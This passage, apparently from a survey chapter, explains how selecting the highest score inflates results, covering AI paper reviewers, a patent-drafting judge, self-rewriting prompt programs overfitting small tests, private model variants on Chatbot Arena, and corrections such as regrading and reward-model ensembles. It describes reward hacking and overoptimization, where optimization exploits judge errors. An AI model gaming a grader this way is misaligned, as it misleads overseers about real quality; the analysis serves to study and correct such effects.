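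Some papers scored low in every round. Most were human-written studies of the failures and risks of AI systems, such as audits of bias. GPT-5.5's average score for this group was 5.00 at the start and 4.75 after five revisions. The researchers chose the group because its scores were still low at the end, so the selection partly explains the lack of progress. A separate comparison avoids this problem by pairing papers of this kind with papers that proposed new methods and had received the same score from human reviewers. The three AI reviewers scored the papers on failures and risks between 0.31 and 0.48 points lower. This looks like a fixed error tied to the subject, which an author cannot remove by resubmitting unless they change the subject.

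AI reviewers also scored the AI-written papers higher than the human-written ones, by 0.14 to 0.33 points. The agent that wrote them had run no experiments. It had predicted the results, with a limit on how large an improvement it could report. For the 15 matched pairs in which the AI-written paper had the largest lead, people who did not know which paper was AI-written preferred the human one in 57% of judgments and the AI one in 33%.

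These human readers were independent of the AI reviewer, as a second model would not have been. But the researchers had chosen the pairs with the largest leads, where an error in favour of the AI-written paper is most likely. The result therefore shows that the AI reviewer's most confident preferences for AI-written papers were often wrong, but not that people would prefer the human-written papers across all 100 pairs.

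### Patents and one attorney

*Vibe Patenting* (Koike-Akino, Blaykhman and colleagues, 2026) tested revision on patent applications, in which experts look for specific things. AI systems wrote the applications from scientific reports, and a language-model judge scored each draft from 1 to 10 on five criteria. The judge graded every draft five times and the researchers averaged the scores, which reduces the variance of the fresh noise to a fifth.

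In one experiment, an AI drafter revised applications for nine inventions over four rounds, given either the judge's report or only a general request to improve the draft. The researchers ran the experiment with a low and a high setting for how long the drafter could reason.

| Drafter | First draft | After four rounds without the report | After four rounds with the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little reasoning | 5.43 | 6.33 | 6.71 |
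| Extensive reasoning | 6.26 | 6.73 | 7.18 |

These scores are averages from the final round rather than the best one, so luck can explain little of the rise. At least half of the rise also occurred when the drafter never saw the report. Seeing the report added another 0.38 to 0.45 points, which could reflect useful advice or a better fit to the judge's fixed errors.

A patent attorney who took no part in the revision scored 22 of the drafts on the same criteria. The attorney's agreement with the judge varied greatly by criterion.

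| Criterion | Correlation with the attorney | Judge's average score minus the attorney's |
|---|---|---|
| Figures | 0.83 | +2.6 |
| Technical disclosure | 0.62 | +3.4 |
| Readiness for filing | 0.21 | +1.6 |
| Strength of the claims | 0.10 | +0.1 |
| Resilience in examination | 0.04 | +1.6 |
| Overall | 0.72 | +1.9 |

The judge's ranking of the drafts was almost unrelated to the attorney's on claims, which define what a patent protects, and on resilience in examination, which is how well the application would withstand objections from the patent office. The rankings were similar on figures and disclosure, but the judge gave far higher scores than the attorney. This leniency alone would not mislead a drafter who compares two versions.

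A low correlation can also arise when the drafts being scored are similar in quality. The judge and the attorney gave the claims scores that differed by only 0.3 points on average, so the drafts may have had claims of nearly equal strength. With only one attorney, it is also impossible to tell how closely a second would have agreed with the first.

The attorney was a more independent check than another AI reviewer, but the comparison tested how well the judge ranks drafts, not whether the attorney would have scored an application higher after four rounds of revision. The overall correlation of 0.72 is no substitute for that test, because it combines criteria on which the judge ranks drafts well with others on which it does hardly better than chance. A drafter who revises until the overall score rises may end up with better figures and a fuller description but claims as weak as before.

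## Repeated attempts on one small test or leaderboard

A short test can give an inaccurate score even if its answer key is always right. Suppose a language model can solve 60% of all school mathematics problems of a certain kind. On a test of 16 such problems chosen at random, its score has a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points. With 256 problems, the standard deviation is about 3 points.

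The error due to the choice of test problems is random when developers draw the problems, but it stays fixed if they retest the same model on them and it always gives the same answers. Such a model gets the same score each time, so testing it again gains nothing. A modified model answers some of the problems differently, so its error is partly new. Developers who test many versions on the same problems and keep the best one are therefore in much the same position as someone who uses best-of-n with a single reward model.

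Only the problems on which two versions differ affect the comparison between them. If a modification changes the result on 10% of all problems, helping as often as it hurts, its measured gain has a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points on 16 problems and 2 on 256. The 16-problem test can hardly detect a real improvement of 3 points.

### A program that rewrites its own instructions

Hu and Tang, whose formula divides a winner's score into quality and error, also measured what happens when a program reuses a small test many times. A small language model, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, followed a one-sentence instruction such as "Classify the question." In each of 20 rounds, the same model was given its current instruction and four of its mistakes, and wrote four new versions of the instruction. The program scored these on a fixed set of selection items. If the best new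 version scored higher than the current instruction, it replaced it.

The three tasks were sorting questions into 50 types, sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types, and solving school mathematics problems. Hu and Tang also scored the instructions on 600 held-out items that were not used in the selection. They ran the program eight times in each of four settings. The table gives the average results for the final instructions in percentage points, using held-out accuracy as a proxy for true quality.

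| Model and task | Real gain, 16 items | Inflation, 16 items | Real gain, 256 items | Inflation, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, question types | 13.7 | 17.3 | 24.2 | 1.4 |
| 7B, question types | 14.0 | 16.6 | 20.4 | 1.3 |
| 1.5B, bank messages | −0.6 | 13.2 | −0.5 | 2.7 |
| 1.5B, school mathematics | 1.5 | 19.6 | 3.1 | 4.9 |

Inflation was 13 to 20 points with 16 selection items and 1 to 5 points with 256. With 16 items, the score on bank messages rose by 12.5 points during the run while held-out accuracy fell slightly, so someone reading only the program's log would have seen steady progress.

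The program had few good rewrites to choose from. In separate runs, Hu and Tang scored every rewrite on held-out items. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction was often an improvement, especially for question types. Depending on the model and task, only 4 to 39% of later rewrites were better than the instruction they would have replaced, and the average later rewrite lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 points.

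When most changes are harmful, the accepted ones tend to be those with the luckiest scores. Suppose a rewrite lowers accuracy by 8 points and the error in its measured gain has a standard deviation of 8 points. The program accepts the rewrite only if the error adds more than 8 points, which happens 16% of the time. In those cases, the error adds 12 points on average, so the program records a gain of about 4 points for a change that lowers accuracy by 8.

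### Lock-in

On a reused test, replacements don't each add several points of inflation, because a lucky score makes the current instruction harder to replace. If they did, a long run could greatly overstate its progress. Suppose the current instruction has a true score of 60% but scored 72% on the selection items. The program rejects a rewrite with a true score of 65% unless luck adds more than 7 points. Hu and Tang call this possible mechanism lock-in.

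The effect depends on reusing the items. If the program drew new items in every round, the current instruction would lose its lucky score, and the next rewrite would need only a little luck to beat it. Each replacement would then add another reported gain, and their total could grow without limit while accuracy fell.

Inflation grew more slowly in later rounds of the experiment. With 16 items, and after subtracting the starting instruction's own error, it averaged 7.6 points in rounds 1 to 3, 11.8 in rounds 4 to 10 and 13.6 in rounds 11 to 20. The expected maximum of a growing set of random numbers rises in nearly the same way. If all the rewrites were equally good and had independent errors, the highest score so far would average 59% of its rounds 11 to 20 level in rounds 1 to 3, and 86% in rounds 4 to 10. The measured shares are 56% and 87%. The close match is partly a coincidence, since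 most rewrites were worse than the current instruction and their errors were correlated. But it suggests that a run on a reused test inflates scores much as one long best-of-n selection would.

A comparison by Hu and Tang also gives more direct evidence of lock-in. They predicted how much each accepted rewrite's measured gain would exceed its gain on new items, where the current instruction does not benefit from a lucky score. For replacements in the first round with 16 items, the predicted overstatement was 9.0 points and the observed overstatement was 9.1. For replacements of an instruction that the program had already selected on the same items, the prediction was 9.7 points but the observed overstatement was only 5.2. This fits lock-in, although the experiment did not isolate the cause.

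Lock-in may also block real improvements. In the later rounds of runs with 256 items, 16% of rewrites had higher held-out accuracy than the current instruction, but only 1.7% had a higher selection score. But most of the rejected improvements were smaller than 1.8 points, and 600 held-out items are too few to reliably distinguish such small gains from zero.

On the other hand, reusing the same selection items may keep out harmful changes. In one trial, Hu and Tang drew new selection items in every round. The program replaced its instruction 33 times instead of 16, and its real gain was 14.4 points instead of 21.3. Three runs are too few to establish that reuse helps, and the runs with new items also had fewer valid rewrites to choose from.

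### Predictions that failed

Hu and Tang wrote down five predictions before starting the main runs. Only the one about inflation held in most settings.

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| More selection items reduce inflation | Clear in three of four settings; on bank messages the reduction was 10.5 points but just missed significance |
| More selection items lead to better instructions | True for question types, not for school mathematics |
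| With 16 items, accuracy on bank messages falls below its starting point | Not confirmed; accuracy fell in four of eight runs, by 0.6 points on average over all eight |
| A threshold based on earlier runs beats accepting any higher score | Not confirmed; 2.1 points worse on average |
| Choosing on half the items and confirming on the other half beats accepting any higher score | Not confirmed; 1.6 points worse on average |

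The threshold had worked in a simpler test, where Hu and Tang looked at single decisions on new sets of 16 items. It improved the average decision by 0.77 points, mainly by rejecting more rewrites. In complete runs on reused items, lock-in may already have made the program cautious enough. Stricter rules also reject good changes. A standard significance test with 16 items allowed only three replacements in 16 runs on question types and lost most of the possible improvement.

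A larger test does not always lead to a better instruction either, because it leaves fewer evaluations for trying other versions. Hu and Tang also tested GEPA, an existing tool that rewrites instructions, with about 2,250 evaluations per run. On question types, the reported gain was 45.0 points with a 16-item test and 17.0 points with a 256-item test, but the real gains were 18.5 and 19.0 points. GEPA collected 91 candidate programs with the small test and 9 with the large one. The small test led to an instruction that was about as good, but it overstated the gain by 26.5 points.

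The inflation persisted with a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, that started from an instruction it had already improved. With 16 items, the program reported average gains of 14.8 points on question types and 11.7 on bank messages. Held-out accuracy fell by 1.5 points on question types and rose by 0.2 on bank messages.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

A public leaderboard can have the same problem when companies test many versions of a model and publish one. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website that ranks language models by human votes. A visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. A Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into scores, on a scale where a lead of 100 points means a 64% chance of winning a vote. Each score has some error because it depends on the limited sample of visitors and prompts that the model happens to get.

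*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of about 2 million of these comparisons and found that some companies had been testing several unreleased variants of a model at once under anonymous names. Meta tested 27 variants on the main leaderboard in the weeks before it released Llama 4. Google tested 10 in the first three months of 2025. A company could see its variants' scores, release the best variant and leave the other scores unpublished.

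Singh and colleagues simulated how much a company could gain in this way. The paper's summary gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, but the main text gives about 50 points from 20 variants. These figures can't describe the same simulation, because more variants should give a larger gain.

In practice, some variants are better than others, so picking the highest score can also improve quality, as it does in best-of-n.

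### Two copies of one model

To rule out differences in quality, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of the model Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of roughly 21 points.

If these margins are 95% confidence intervals, the scores of two identical models would differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. The result is therefore unsurprising, but a company that publishes the higher score still benefits from the noise. The better of two identical copies would score about 6 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 22 points too high. The observed 17-point gap is the difference between the two copies' scores, so it overstates the expected inflation from choosing the higher one.

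The copies resemble the projects that students resubmitted without any commits. In both cases, new people judged the same work and gave it a different score, and the submitter could keep the higher one. The evidence that the work was the same is better for the copies, because Singh and colleagues knew they were identical, whereas some of the students may have corrected a link or uploaded a new file.

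The parallel has limits, though. The students usually resubmitted after a low grade, so regression to the mean contributed to their gains. The copies ran at about the same time, and neither was submitted in response to the other's score. The students' average gain was also much larger in practical terms, at 28% of the grading scale, while a 17-point lead on Chatbot Arena means only a 52% chance of winning a vote. The experiment involved one pair of copies, compared with 135 students.

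Another difference is that a student's grade is final once recorded, whereas a released model keeps collecting votes. A lucky score should therefore move towards the model's true level over time.

Singh and colleagues also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059. That 38-point gap is harder to attribute to chance and probably includes a real difference in quality.

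### The operator's reply

LMArena, the company that runs the leaderboard, disputed much of the paper in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the two copies' confidence intervals overlapped, so their scores were consistent with equal quality. This is correct, but it doesn't answer the concern about selection, because choosing the highest score exploits this ordinary variation.

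LMArena's stronger objection to the simulation was that Singh and colleagues had arbitrarily chosen how widely the scores vary, which affects the size of the simulated gain. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points from 50 variants after 3,000 votes. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) independently projects a similar gain, 10 points from 27 variants, assuming 3,464 votes per model, the median when a model joins the leaderboard. In the paper's smaller sample of 4,676 votes across all models, the gain was 56 points.

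Dividing each gain by the expected maximum for that number of variants gives the standard deviation of the scores behind it.

| Estimate | Variants | Gain of the highest score | Implied standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues, summary | 10 | 100 | 65 |
| Singh and colleagues, main text | 20 | 50 | 27 |
| *Hidden Measurement Error*, small sample | 27 | 56 | 28 |
| *Hidden Measurement Error*, usual number of votes | 27 | 10 | 5 |
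| LMArena | 50 | 11 | 5 |

The estimates differ mainly because they assume different amounts of variation. With a few thousand votes per model, luck probably adds about 10 points, which can change a model's rank but barely affects its chance of winning a vote. With fewer votes, the gain can be several times larger. The simulated spread may also include real differences between variants, so part of that gain may not be inflation.

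LMArena also argued that the bias soon disappears because new visitors keep voting. Suppose luck has made a model's score 10 points too high after 2,000 votes. If those votes still count, 2,000 new votes reduce the expected error to 5 points, and 18,000 new votes reduce it to 1 point. But new votes reduce only the error that came from luck. If most visitors prefer long answers or bulleted lists regardless of their content, a company can select a variant that suits this taste, and new visitors will keep rewarding it.

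Fresh votes also help only if the company releases the model it tested. Before the dispute, Meta had put a special version of Llama 4 on the leaderboard. The operator said in an April 2025 statement, which Willison (2025) reproduced on a blog, that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customized to appeal to human voters. Any rise in its score did not necessarily apply to the version people could download.

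The two sides also disagree about fairness. Singh and colleagues say that only a few companies knew they could test several variants, and they found no private tests by academic laboratories. LMArena says that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as capacity allowed. Both sides have an interest in the dispute. LMArena runs the leaderboard, and several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which competes on it and, according to LMArena, had tested nine unreleased models there in early 2025.

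In another early reply, the operator stressed that it published only the score of the model a company released. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, objected that this policy allows cherry-picking, because the company can decide which model to release after seeing the scores. Willison wanted the leaderboard to show how many variants a company had tested and how each had scored.

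### What changed afterwards

The operator, LMArena, kept private testing but clarified some of its rules. A mid-2025 version of its *Chatbot Arena Policy* explicitly allows all developers to test several variants before release. In it, LMArena also promised to publish a list of retired models and all votes behind the leaderboard.

In its reply to the paper, LMArena promised to mark a released model's score as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes, if the model's developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena added a similar label, "preliminary", on September 18, 2025. This label applies to any model that visitors tested anonymously before its release, regardless of the number of variants. But it stays until the model has "enough" fresh votes, with no fixed number.

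Arena's current rules, in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still let companies test several variants, receive the results privately and withdraw an unreleased model. Companies cannot stop the test of a public model once it has begun. A company that wants a leaderboard score shortly before a model's general release must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. This requirement addresses the problem with Llama 4.

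Arena has not adopted the paper's two main proposals on private testing, which were to publish the scores of all variants and to set a fixed limit, such as three variants at a time. Leaderboard readers can so far see that a score is preliminary, but not how many attempts preceded it. Private testing is common. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports more than 300 tests of unreleased models, alongside more than 400 public models.

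### Variants that resemble each other

Inflation depends on the number of variants, how similar they are, and how the test scores them. A company gains nothing by submitting identical copies to a fixed test, but on Chatbot Arena each copy gets different votes, so the copies' scores differ by chance and the best one is inflated. The variants of a new model are usually more alike than unrelated models but less alike than identical copies.

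*How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) calculates how much the similarity between variants matters when a company submits only its best one. With 27 variants, the lead needed for statistical significance was the same as for 5 to 19 independent attempts, depending on how strongly the variants' scores were correlated.

Variants of a model that agree on most questions can still have fairly independent errors in their total scores. Yang and Chen trained five versions of a small model and gave them two tests, one with 14,042 general-knowledge questions and one with 1,319 mathematics problems. The final score was the average of the two test results. The versions' answers to individual questions typically had a correlation of about 0.9, but the correlation between their final scores was only 0.46. The shorter mathematics test caused 91% of the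 random variation in the final score, and the versions agreed much less on its problems. The 0.46 correlation depends on treating the questions as independent. When Yang and Chen instead treated each subject in the general-knowledge test as a block, the correlation rose to 0.92.

They then examined the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked models by their average result on six fixed tests. Among 394 pairs of neighbouring models from different developers, only three had a statistically significant difference, even without correcting for hidden variants. Luck in the choice of questions could easily have produced most of the other differences.

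The first-place model's lead was significant if its developer had tested no other variants. It would have remained significant with up to 13 to 17 hidden variants whose scores had correlations of about 0.4 to 0.6. With 27 variants, the lead would be significant only if the correlation were at least 0.69, or 0.85 after allowing for uncertainty in the estimates. Outsiders do not know how many variants the developer tested or how similar they were.

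## Corrections: fresh regrading, more graders and discounted scores

Selecting the highest of several scores may overstate the winner's quality, and it may also pick a candidate that is worse than one that lost. A remedy for one problem may not help with the other. For example, when a leaderboard collects fresh votes on a released model, readers get a more accurate score, but the company has already chosen which variant to release.

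| Remedy | Error it removes | Error it leaves | What it corrects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regrading the winner with the same grader | Fresh noise | Fixed error | Reported score |
| Regrading the winner with another grader | Fresh noise and the first grader's own fixed error | Shared error | Reported score |
| Counting the last or average grade | Some of the fresh noise | Lucky first grades that students keep | Reported score |
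| Averaging several graders | Much of the error that differs between them | Shared error | Both |
| Shrinking scores by their reliability | Inflation on average | Errors in single scores, and shared error | Reported score, and the choice if reliability varies |
| Penalising unfamiliar answers | Overrating of unusual answers | Overrating of familiar ones | Choice |
| Limiting n | Harm from extreme scores | Inflation at the chosen n | Choice |
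| Voting among the winners of random subsets | Luck of a few high scores | A steady preference for one wrong answer | Choice |

### Regrading the winner

Grading the winner again removes the inflation caused by noise that changes with each grading. The second score has to replace the first, because averaging the two would keep half of that inflation.

Regrading with the same model does not remove its fixed error. In the earlier example of a judge with fixed error and fresh noise, the winner still scored 2.05 above the average candidate on a second run, although its true lead was 1.25. If a different judge regraded, with errors independent of the first judge's, the measured lead would be 1.25 on average. If the two judges shared half of their error variance, it would be about 1.88.

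The best second grader is therefore one with a different origin from the first. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models built on the same language model as the first grader still gave more generous scores as the reward models grew from 220 million to 3 billion parameters.

Bastani and colleagues explain why a second model can fail even if it was trained on separate data. A simple model may have the wrong shape, such as a straight line where the real relation is curved. A flexible model usually pulls its predictions towards the average where it has little data. Two models of the same type tend to make these errors in the same places, and selection favours options whose scores these errors inflate.

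Their alternative for data-driven decisions uses real outcomes instead of predictions. Suppose an agency once placed refugees at random in ten cities. A new placement rule will agree with the random placement for about one refugee in ten, and how many of those refugees found work shows how well the rule works. This method avoids the second model's errors but is much less precise, because it ignores about nine refugees in ten.

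Hu and Tang tested regrading on programs that rewrite their own instructions. They scored the starting instruction and a late one on 64 items that the program had never used for selection. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of what a run with 16 selection items uses to score its candidates. Regrading removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut the root-mean-square error from 15.5 to 5.7 points.

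An error of 5.7 points is still as large as a typical gain. If two instructions give different results on 20% of items, the measured difference between them on 64 items has a standard deviation of about 5.6 points from chance alone. Hu and Tang estimate that detecting gains of a few points would take a few hundred items. Regrading therefore works well for correcting the average over many runs but poorly for judging a single run.

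A program can also use a second grading to decide whether to accept the winner. In Hu and Tang's trials, choosing on half the items and confirming on the other half did not help overall. With the larger model on question types, it led to worse instructions in all eight pairs of runs, by 6.4 points on average. With 16 items, each half had only eight, which is too few to choose well or to confirm a real improvement.

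### Rules for counting grades

A course can reduce inflation by changing which grade counts. The table continues the example in which every project deserves 35, grading noise has a standard deviation of 8, and students resubmit unchanged work after a grade below 33. Here they may resubmit once, and grades have no maximum.

| Grade that counts | Average for students who keep their first grade | Average for students who resubmit | Class average |
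|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 40.2 | 36.0 | 38.5 |
| Last | 40.2 | 35.0 | 38.1 |
| Average of the two | 40.2 | 31.1 | 36.5 |
| First (no resubmission) | 40.2 | 27.3 | 35.0 |

Counting the last grade instead of the highest hardly changes the class average, because most of the inflation comes from students who were lucky the first time and stopped. But on average, it gives the students who resubmit the grade they deserve. Averaging the two grades brings the class average closer to 35 but leaves the unlucky students almost 4 points short. It also penalises real improvement, since a student who raises a project's true quality from 25 to 35 would get about 30.

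For the 135 students in the data-cleaning course who made no commits, averaging the first and last grades would have given about 32 instead of 38. Which figure is closer to the truth depends on how unlucky their first grades were.

Limiting resubmission reduces inflation but doesn't remove it. If the last grade counts and students keep resubmitting until they reach 33, the class average is 40.2. A limit of two resubmissions lowers it to 39.3, and a limit of one lowers it to 38.1. As with the conference papers, a strict limit keeps out some good projects as well as weak ones.

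Another option is to show graders the earlier version, so that they can see whether anything has changed. If they also see the old grade, they will probably stay close to it. The errors of the two gradings would then have some correlation r, and keeping the higher grade would add

0.56 σ √(1 − r)

With σ = 8 and r = 0.5, the gain falls from 4.5 points to 3.2. But it would fall partly because the new graders repeat the first graders' mistakes, so a student with an unfairly low grade would find it harder to get a fair one. Showing the new graders the changes without the old grade might avoid this.

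All these figures are calculations that assume students behave the same way under every rule. Simulated conferences are the closest thing to a test. Zhang and colleagues found that combining a paper's new reviews with its old ones reduced the number of reviews needed but hardly raised the best quality a conference could achieve.

### Averaging several graders

Averaging several graders' scores for every candidate can change which one wins, unlike regrading, which happens after the choice. The next table again uses the 16 candidates whose quality and error both have a standard deviation of 1. The judge in the second row has the same mixture of fixed error and fresh noise as before.

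| Scores used for selection | Error variance | Rise in score | Rise in quality | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge, one run | 1 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| One judge, average of four runs | 0.73 | 2.32 | 1.34 | 0.98 |
| Four judges, half of the error variance shared | 0.625 | 2.25 | 1.39 | 0.87 |
| Very many judges, half of the error variance shared | 0.50 | 2.16 | 1.44 | 0.72 |
| Four judges, independent errors | 0.25 | 1.97 | 1.58 | 0.39 |

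Four independent judges cut inflation by more than two-thirds and also pick better answers. If the judges share half of their error variance, four of them cut inflation by less than a third, and even an unlimited number leaves more inflation than four independent judges. The winning score falls in every case, so a lower winning score can mean that selection has improved.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove a limit on inflation that does not require error to be independent of quality. If v is the variance of the averaged error and its tails are no heavier than a normal curve's, expected inflation is at most

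√(2v ln n)

apart from any leniency that applies to all the candidates. For four judges with half of their error variance shared, this gives 1.86, about twice the inflation in the table. The limit is loose because it has to cover cases in which the errors depend on quality in the worst possible way.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a similar result for training a language model on the average of several reward models. If the reward models are right on average, the shortfall from the best achievable quality shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of their number, so using four times as many halves it. If they share a bias, adding more produces a model optimized for the biased average.

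In one test by Afrin and Shihab, four reward models were worth only about 1.5 independent ones, close to the 1.6 in the half-shared example. The 1.5 may be too low, because the study used another learned model as the stand-in for quality. If that model underrates an answer by 2 points, all four graders appear to overrate it by 2 points, so its mistakes look like errors they share.

A second test avoided this problem by using school mathematics problems with known answers. A very small language model wrote 32 candidates for each of 120 test questions. Selecting by the average score of five reward models gave a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than selecting by a single model did on average. Score inflation also fell clearly. But the reward models were poor at recognising correct answers, and even with averaging they picked one for only 10% of questions, although about 37% had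 one among the candidates.

### How many peers

Averaging more peers works better against inflation from resubmitting unchanged work than averaging more judges does in best-of-n, because errors that most peers share do not inflate the grade when the work is unchanged. If one peer's noise is 8 points, the higher of two grades is 4.5 points too high on average with one peer per grade, 2.3 with four and 1.1 with sixteen.

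Inflation also depends on how the course combines the reviews. If four attempts at the same project each get one peer grade, the highest grade is expected to be 8.2 points above the project's true quality. Averaging the same four grades removes the inflation.

*Optimizing Peer Grading* (Paul, Shah and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 87 studies of how courses assign graders and how many they need. Three graders per submission was the most common number, and many studies recommend three to five. In one study, the error dropped sharply as the number of graders rose from one to four, moderately from four to six, and very little after that. Another found large improvements up to five graders and moderate ones up to eight. In a third, accuracy rose from 83% with four graders to 93% with ten.

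This pattern is expected from averaging. Going from one grader to four halves the independent part of the error, and halving it again takes sixteen graders. Shared error makes the benefit level off sooner. More graders per submission also mean more work for each student, as does every resubmission. According to many of the studies, students lose interest or rush when they have more than five submissions to review.

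Assigning graders more carefully can help without adding reviews. About three-quarters of the systems in the review assigned graders at random, which can give one student three careless graders and another none. Some courses instead give every submission one grader from each of several skill groups. This should make sets of graders more alike and so reduce the benefit of resubmitting, although Paul and colleagues found few direct comparisons with random assignment.

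### Groups of reward models

Coste and colleagues, whose experiment with 25% flipped labels showed the limits of averaging, also tried two more cautious ways to combine five reward models. One takes the lowest of the five scores. The other subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

average score − λ × variance of the scores

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose three reward models give one answer 9, 2 and 2 and another 4, 4 and 4. The average favours the first answer, 4.3 to 4. The lowest score favours the second, and so does the penalty with λ = 0.5, because the first answer's scores have a variance of 10.9.

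When labels were flipped, the plain average led to overoptimization, but neither cautious rule did. Groups of reward models reached gold scores up to about 75% higher than single models when labels were flipped, and about 30% higher when they were clean. These percentages depend on where zero falls on the gold scale, so they show a clear improvement but not how large it is in practice. Four or five reward models were enough, and a larger group would probably add little.

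Later results for cautious rules were less encouraging. Using human preferences, Eisenstein and colleagues found only small differences between ways of combining scores, and taking the lowest score usually did worse than taking the average. If an arbitrary constant makes one reward model's scores low enough, that model always gives the lowest score and so decides every choice, whereas the constant doesn't affect a ranking by average. Afrin and Shihab likewise found no rule that selected clearly better answers than the plain average.

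How the reward models differ seems to matter more. In best-of-n tests by Eisenstein and colleagues, a larger reward model compared the selected summaries with unselected ones. Summaries chosen by a single reward model won 85.3% of these comparisons, those chosen by five reward models built on the same language model won 87.3%, and those chosen by five built on different language models won 90%. Using different language models is more expensive because each has to be trained from scratch.

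No way of combining scores helps when all the reward models overrate the same thing. In the preference data for a chatbot, lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained the chatbot on the combined score of five reward models, the share of lists rose to roughly half. Because all five models overrated lists, comparing their scores could not reveal the problem.

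### Shrinking high scores

A cheaper correction needs no new grades. It discounts high scores according to their reliability h², using the earlier formula for a candidate's expected quality:

μ + h² (S − μ)

Shrinkage removes the winner's inflation on average. If all scores are equally reliable, it keeps the candidates in the same order, so it corrects the reported score without changing which candidate is chosen.

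Discounting scores can change the choice when some scores are more reliable than others. Suppose a class averages 30 points, and true quality and one peer's noise both have a standard deviation of 6. One project has 40 points from a single peer, and another has an average of 38 from four peers. Their reliabilities are 0.5 and 0.8. Multiplying each project's distance from the class average by its reliability gives estimates of 35 and 36.4, so the second project now ranks higher.

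Hu and Tang estimated the reliability from each program's own records and used it to shrink the gain at every replacement. Over 151 runs with 16 selection items, this largely removed the average overstatement. But across combinations of model and task, the average corrected gain still ranged from 8.5 points too low to 5.8 points too high. If the current instruction happens to do badly on the 16 items, all of its rewrites look better than they are, and comparing the rewrites with each other cannot reveal this.

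The same problem affects any estimate of reliability that comes from agreement among graders. Afrin and Shihab prove that no one can tell from judges' scores alone how much error the judges share. If every judge gives an essay an 8, the essay may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 6 and every judge may be 2 points too generous. For the Brazilian essays, the judges' agreement is 0.72, but the estimate from human marks is 0.27. If the lower figure is closer to the truth, using 0.72 to shrink scores would discount a high score far too little.

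An outside measure of quality is therefore necessary, but it has errors of its own. Using two outside measures with independent errors would solve this in theory, because a mistake in one would not recur in the other. But the two learned models that Afrin and Shihab tried had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended questions. Afrin and Shihab also tried to guarantee a limit on inflation from real data, but 80 pairs of answers were far too few to give a useful limit. They estimate that it would take about 100,000 pairs.

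### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Shrinkage treats all high scores alike, although a reward model is more likely to be wrong about answers unlike those it was trained on. *From Curiosity to Caution* describes a penalty for such answers. A small network learns to predict the reward model's internal representation of typical answers. Its predictions are poor for unusual answers, so the system subtracts a multiple of the prediction error from the reward score. Training the network requires questions and answers but no quality labels, and using it takes about as much compute as scoring each answer a second time.

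The table gives the accuracy of the selected answers in percent, first at the best n and then with 512 candidates.

| Test | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Reward model with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 79.3, then 71.5 | 81.3, then 80.3 | 82.6, then 81.1 |
| Competition mathematics | 11.5, then 8.5 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 12.3, then 10.1 |
| Hard reasoning tasks | 17.3, then 1.7 | 22.9, then 22.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |

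On school mathematics, the penalty prevented most of the fall and raised the best accuracy by 3.3 percentage points. On the two harder tests, the system did better when it ignored the reward score and chose the most typical answer. The penalty's success on these tests is encouraging, because the network had learned only from answers to school mathematics problems. But the comparison also shows that this reward model was poor on hard problems, and a better one would leave less for the penalty to correct.

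Part of the benefit may come from penalizing unusual formatting. The long, wrong answer to the laundry problem, which the reward model ranked first of a thousand, also lacked the required format for the final number. The penalty moved it to 996th. An unusual format is easy to detect, but a familiar-looking answer with a wrong calculation would get little penalty. The method could also reject a solution for being original.

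### Choosing n

A developer can also avoid overoptimization by stopping before quality falls. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, propose a way to find the best n from one sample of answers with both reward scores and true-quality scores. Rank the answers by reward score and let u be an answer's position from 0 to 1, with quality q(u). The best n satisfies

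∫₀¹ q(u) (1 + n ln u) uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0

Raising n makes answers near the top more likely to win and all others less likely. At n = 16, the dividing line is at about the 94th percentile. The integral is zero when the quality gained above the line equals the quality lost below it.

The method relies on a theorem that quality has at most one turning point as n grows. Khalaf and colleagues state it for any bounded measure of quality, which is too general. For example, answers might be right if their scores lie between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and wrong otherwise. The accuracy of best-of-n then rises from 40% with one candidate to 61% with three, falls to 5% with fifty and rises again to 63% with a thousand.

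The theorem holds if quality rises and then falls only once as the reward score increases, which may be common. A developer who has the sample can avoid this assumption by calculating the expected quality for every n of interest, instead of looking for a single point where the integral is zero.

Khalaf and colleagues also tested a softer form of best-of-n, which picks a candidate at random with probability proportional to e^(λS), where S is the candidate's score. At λ = 0 the scores have no effect, and at very large λ the method always picks the highest-scoring candidate. When they made the reward model misleading for its top-scoring 5% of answers, the best λ gave about 10% more true quality than ordinary best-of-n with around 50 or more candidates.

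Both methods need true-quality scores for a sample, and the quality of that sample limits the result. They improve the choice, but the winning score is still inflated even at the best n, so a developer who wants to report it also has to regrade or shrink it.

### Voting among winners

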